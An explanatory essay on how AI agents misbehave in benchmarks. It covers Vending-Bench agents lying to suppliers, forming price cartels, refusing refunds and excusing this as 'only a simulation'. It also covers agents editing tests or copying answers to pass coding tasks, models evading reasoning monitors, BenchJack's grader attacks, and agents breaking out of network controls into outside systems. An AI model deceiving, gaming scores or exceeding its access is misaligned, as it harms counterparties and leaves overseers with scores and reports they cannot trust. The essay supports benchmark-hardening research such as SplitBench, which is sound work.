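Suppose an agent runs a simulated vending machine business and its score is the final bank balance. It could raise the balance in three ways without running the business any better. It could refuse every refund and keep the money, because the simulated customers never complain to their banks. A more realistic simulator would remove this benefit. It could also lie to a supplier about a rival's prices. That might work on a real supplier too, so the weakness is in the score, which doesn't measure honesty. Or it could find the file that holds the balance and change the number. The score would then no longer measure how the business did, and the developer's mistake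 was to give the agent access to the file.

### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench 2 scores agents by their final balance. In its competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. Andon Labs also reads the transcripts and reports how the agents behaved.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This strict test probably misses some lies. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had just refused to give it. The new supplier matched the $1.00, which cut the cost of a soda by about a quarter, though an honest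 request might also have won a discount. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

The table shows how five leading models behaved. The balances come from runs without competitors, and the cartels (agreements between rivals to keep prices high) come from the arena.

| Model | Balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
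| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

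TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 had already behaved similarly in February 2026, when it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

Some of this conduct takes advantage of the simulator's rules. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an arena run in which Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether its rivals might report it for collusion. The simulator has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but the model found no rule against coordinating prices. It agreed to coordinate and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Price-fixing is a crime in San Francisco, where the simulated machine stands, so a real business would also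 risk prosecution.

The lies to suppliers are harder to classify. A real wholesaler might match an invented quote or might ask to see it. But a language model plays the simulated suppliers, so some of the discounts may depend on suppliers that are too easy to fool. Sending the same emails to human wholesalers would help show how much the discounts depend on this.

### Whether the misconduct pays

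The balances don't show that misconduct increases earnings. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, although it might have earned even more by lying. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but refusing to join cartels can't explain the difference, because neither model had rivals in those runs.

In the arena, collusion did not guarantee a win. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel but finished behind both of the other models. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. This may be because customers in the arena almost always buy the cheapest option, so a seller outside a cartel can take business from its members.

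Opus 4.8's results show how hard it is to separate honesty from skill. Andon Labs found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in earlier Claude models, but the model's balance was much lower than Opus 4.7's. Much of the difference came from ordinary mistakes. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. But Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that advantage may have come from its willingness to deceive them. A cleaner test would run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest, then compare the balances.

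### Agents that recognise the simulation

The models' reasoning sometimes shows that they knew the business wasn't real. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it to a rival as "market stabilization". Andon Labs interprets this as the model finding excuses for conduct it knows is wrong.

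An agent that recognises a simulation can also become more careful. Opus 4.8 was often aware of the simulation and sometimes turned down a cartel because it thought this was probably against the rules. Andon Labs concludes that the model was avoiding a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for staying honest. When Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark, it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. An agent might therefore behave better or worse with real customers, and it could earn more or less.

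Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs also offers a more worrying explanation, which it calls speculative, that the model may avoid the conduct others are most likely to detect rather than the conduct that does the most harm. Insurance fraud differs from lying and collusion in other ways, so one refusal is weak evidence for this explanation.

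Safety tests can also be affected when a model notices that it is in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated every part of a cybersecurity exercise. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

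Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable way to detect this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. This loss of reliability would also affect Andon Labs' count of lies, because one of its two criteria depends on the reasoning. The other needs only the true price and the email.

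### The agent, the instructions or the score

Andon Labs's instructions in Vending-Bench 2 make it easy to excuse the agents. They set maximum profit as the primary goal and tell each agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance. People bluff in card games without being dishonest elsewhere, and an agent could treat the benchmark as that kind of game.

But the instructions also describe a job at a company with suppliers and customers, and few employees would take a profit target as permission to fix prices. Models with the same instructions also behaved differently, so the instructions don't fully explain the misconduct. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally inclined to collude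 would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more chances to form cartels because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

Changing the instructions is the easiest fix to try. Opus 4.5 stopped exploiting a loophole in an airline policy when Anthropic rewrote the policy. If an explicit ban on lies and cartels had the same effect in Vending-Bench, the lack of such a rule would explain much of the agents' conduct there. An agent that kept lying or forming cartels despite the ban would be a greater concern.

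Whether this is a flaw in the score depends on how the score is used. A balance earned partly by lying can still be fair evidence that an agent stays coherent for a simulated year, which is what Andon Labs set out to measure, but it is poor evidence that a company could trust the agent to deal with its suppliers. The benchmark could deduct fines for misconduct from the balance, but a lie that earned more than its fine would still raise the score, just as strengths can outweigh a serious fault in a weighted rubric. Reporting the agent's conduct separately, next to the balance, avoids this problem.

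The score would do more harm as a training reward. If an agent got a discount by inventing a quote, training it on the balance would tend to make it invent more quotes.

### What an auditor can break

None of these agents tampered with the records. Tampering is a bigger problem in programming benchmarks, because the grader usually has to run the agent's code to check whether it works, and that code can interfere with the tests.

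Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, measured how vulnerable benchmarks are. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's grading, search for weaknesses and build an attack. The attack must run through the benchmark's official software and use only information and actions available to an agent in a normal trial.

BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks in May 2026 and found 219 flaws in eight classes. Some benchmarks kept the answers where an agent could read them, and others calculated scores from test results that the agent's code could alter. BenchJack built a working attack for each benchmark and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks.

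Wang and colleagues then alternated attacks and repairs on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on all four, and to zero on two. But BenchJack also did the final check, and a different attacker might find weaknesses it missed. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Grades the Agent?* that BenchJack could still exploit two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, after a round of repairs, partly because the agent and the grader share an environment.

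BenchJack was instructed to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, so its results show what a determined attacker could do. They don't measure how often agents cheat or how many published scores are wrong.

### What agents do unprompted

Some agents cheat without being told to. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs (cited by Wang and colleagues). Both models date from 2025, so the rate may be different for current ones.

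Wang and colleagues also describe the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers reported that it solved 81.4% of tasks on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%, or a little higher if it could have solved some of those tasks itself.

It can be hard to tell from a pass whether an agent cheated. Houlamy and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, which gives agents tests that contradict the written task. An honest solution must fail these tests, so every pass is a case of cheating. Agents passed some of them by changing the tests. The benchmark measures how willing agents are to cheat when honest work can't succeed. They may cheat less often on tasks they can solve.

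### One model with three time horizons

A result that METR published in June 2026 shows how much cheating can affect a measurement. METR summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent works on it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results on many tasks:

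$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. To see why the choice matters, suppose an agent tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

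| Treatment of the four cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon suggested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 (30%) | Below 20 hours |
| Leave out | 3 of 6 (50%) | About 20 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | Above 20 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust, and each treatment in the example has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may not have tried. Counting it as success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Leaving it out would be fair if the agent cheated at random, but agents may cheat more on tasks they can't solve, and dropping those tasks makes the agent look better. The two higher figures are also above 16 hours, and METR had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons that long.

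The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. No amount of extra data would settle which is right, because the attempts don't show what the model would have done without cheating. A better measurement needs tasks where cheating is impossible, or at least never raises the score.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to want to understand how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers. Any account of their motives is an interpretation of what they wrote and did. But if METR is right, hiding the answers may not be enough to stop agents from attacking a grader, because they may still want to know how it works.

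### Keeping the verdict out of the agent's reach

The hotel simulator already has some protection because its grader reads the booking records through calls that the agent can't make. Houlamy and colleagues propose a similar separation for programming tasks in SplitBench, a system published in November 2026. It uses *privilege separation*, a standard security method that gives each part of a system only the access it needs.

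One of the converted tasks asks the agent to extend a small programming language so that it can select every second letter of a word. For "abcdef", the answer is "ace". Grading has five steps:

1. The agent writes its code in one environment. When it finishes, SplitBench shuts that environment down and keeps only the files the agent changed in the permitted folders.
2. SplitBench copies those files into a clean test environment with no network access.
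3. The test environment receives "abcdef" and the instruction to select every second letter, but not the expected answer.
4. The agent's code runs there and sends back its result.
5. A separate program, which holds the expected answer, compares the result with "ace" and decides whether the agent passes.

Even if the agent's code takes over the whole test environment and reports that every test passed, the report has no effect. The code still has to return the right outputs, such as "ace", and on a well-tested task the only practical way to do that is to solve the problem. SplitBench also runs separate groups of tests in fresh environments, so the agent's code can't use one test to change the result of another.

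Developers can publish the grading code as long as they keep the expected answers, any unreleased tests and the seed for random test inputs secret. Agents could then read the code to learn how the scorer works, which would remove one reason to break into other systems.

### How well the separation works

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks they tried from two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 agents did most of the work, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other 22 needed more than a set of files, such as a running service, or required the code to reach a certain speed. On the converted tasks, SplitBench and the original graders gave the same verdict on 98.7% of attempts. Conversion therefore rarely changes a result, but both graders use the same tests, so the results could still be wrong.

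The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, or 54%, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than the original graders', because a conversion had to reject its attacks before it could enter the study.

In a harder experiment, new attackers could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Houlamy and colleagues found that most of the attempts that passed exploited weak tests in the original tasks and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, so a developer who adopts SplitBench also needs better tests.

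Putting the grader in a separate container without also separating the answers seems to give less protection. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who did this with Terminal-Bench tasks and repeatedly strengthened the grader. The strongest attacker that could read the grader still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. This figure isn't directly comparable with SplitBench's 25%, because the attackers and tasks were different.

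SplitBench has other limits:

- It relies on the software that separates the environments. If an agent finds a new bug in that software, it could escape.
- It can restrict which websites an agent visits, but not what the agent does there. In OpenAI's evaluations, agents had used a permitted service to leave notes for other runs.
- The trusted part can have bugs too. During the study, one converted grader let the agent's code choose how much memory the grader would use, which could have exhausted the machine's memory.
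- The conversions make an exception for regression tests, which check that old features still work. There, a false report of success can still affect the verdict.

Privilege separation also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. It would not have changed any of the Vending-Bench balances, because the agents earned that money under the simulator's rules and the records were accurate. It can't help if a benchmark's solutions are public, either. An agent can reproduce a solution it remembers from its training data, and a grader that sees only the output can't distinguish this from solving the task.
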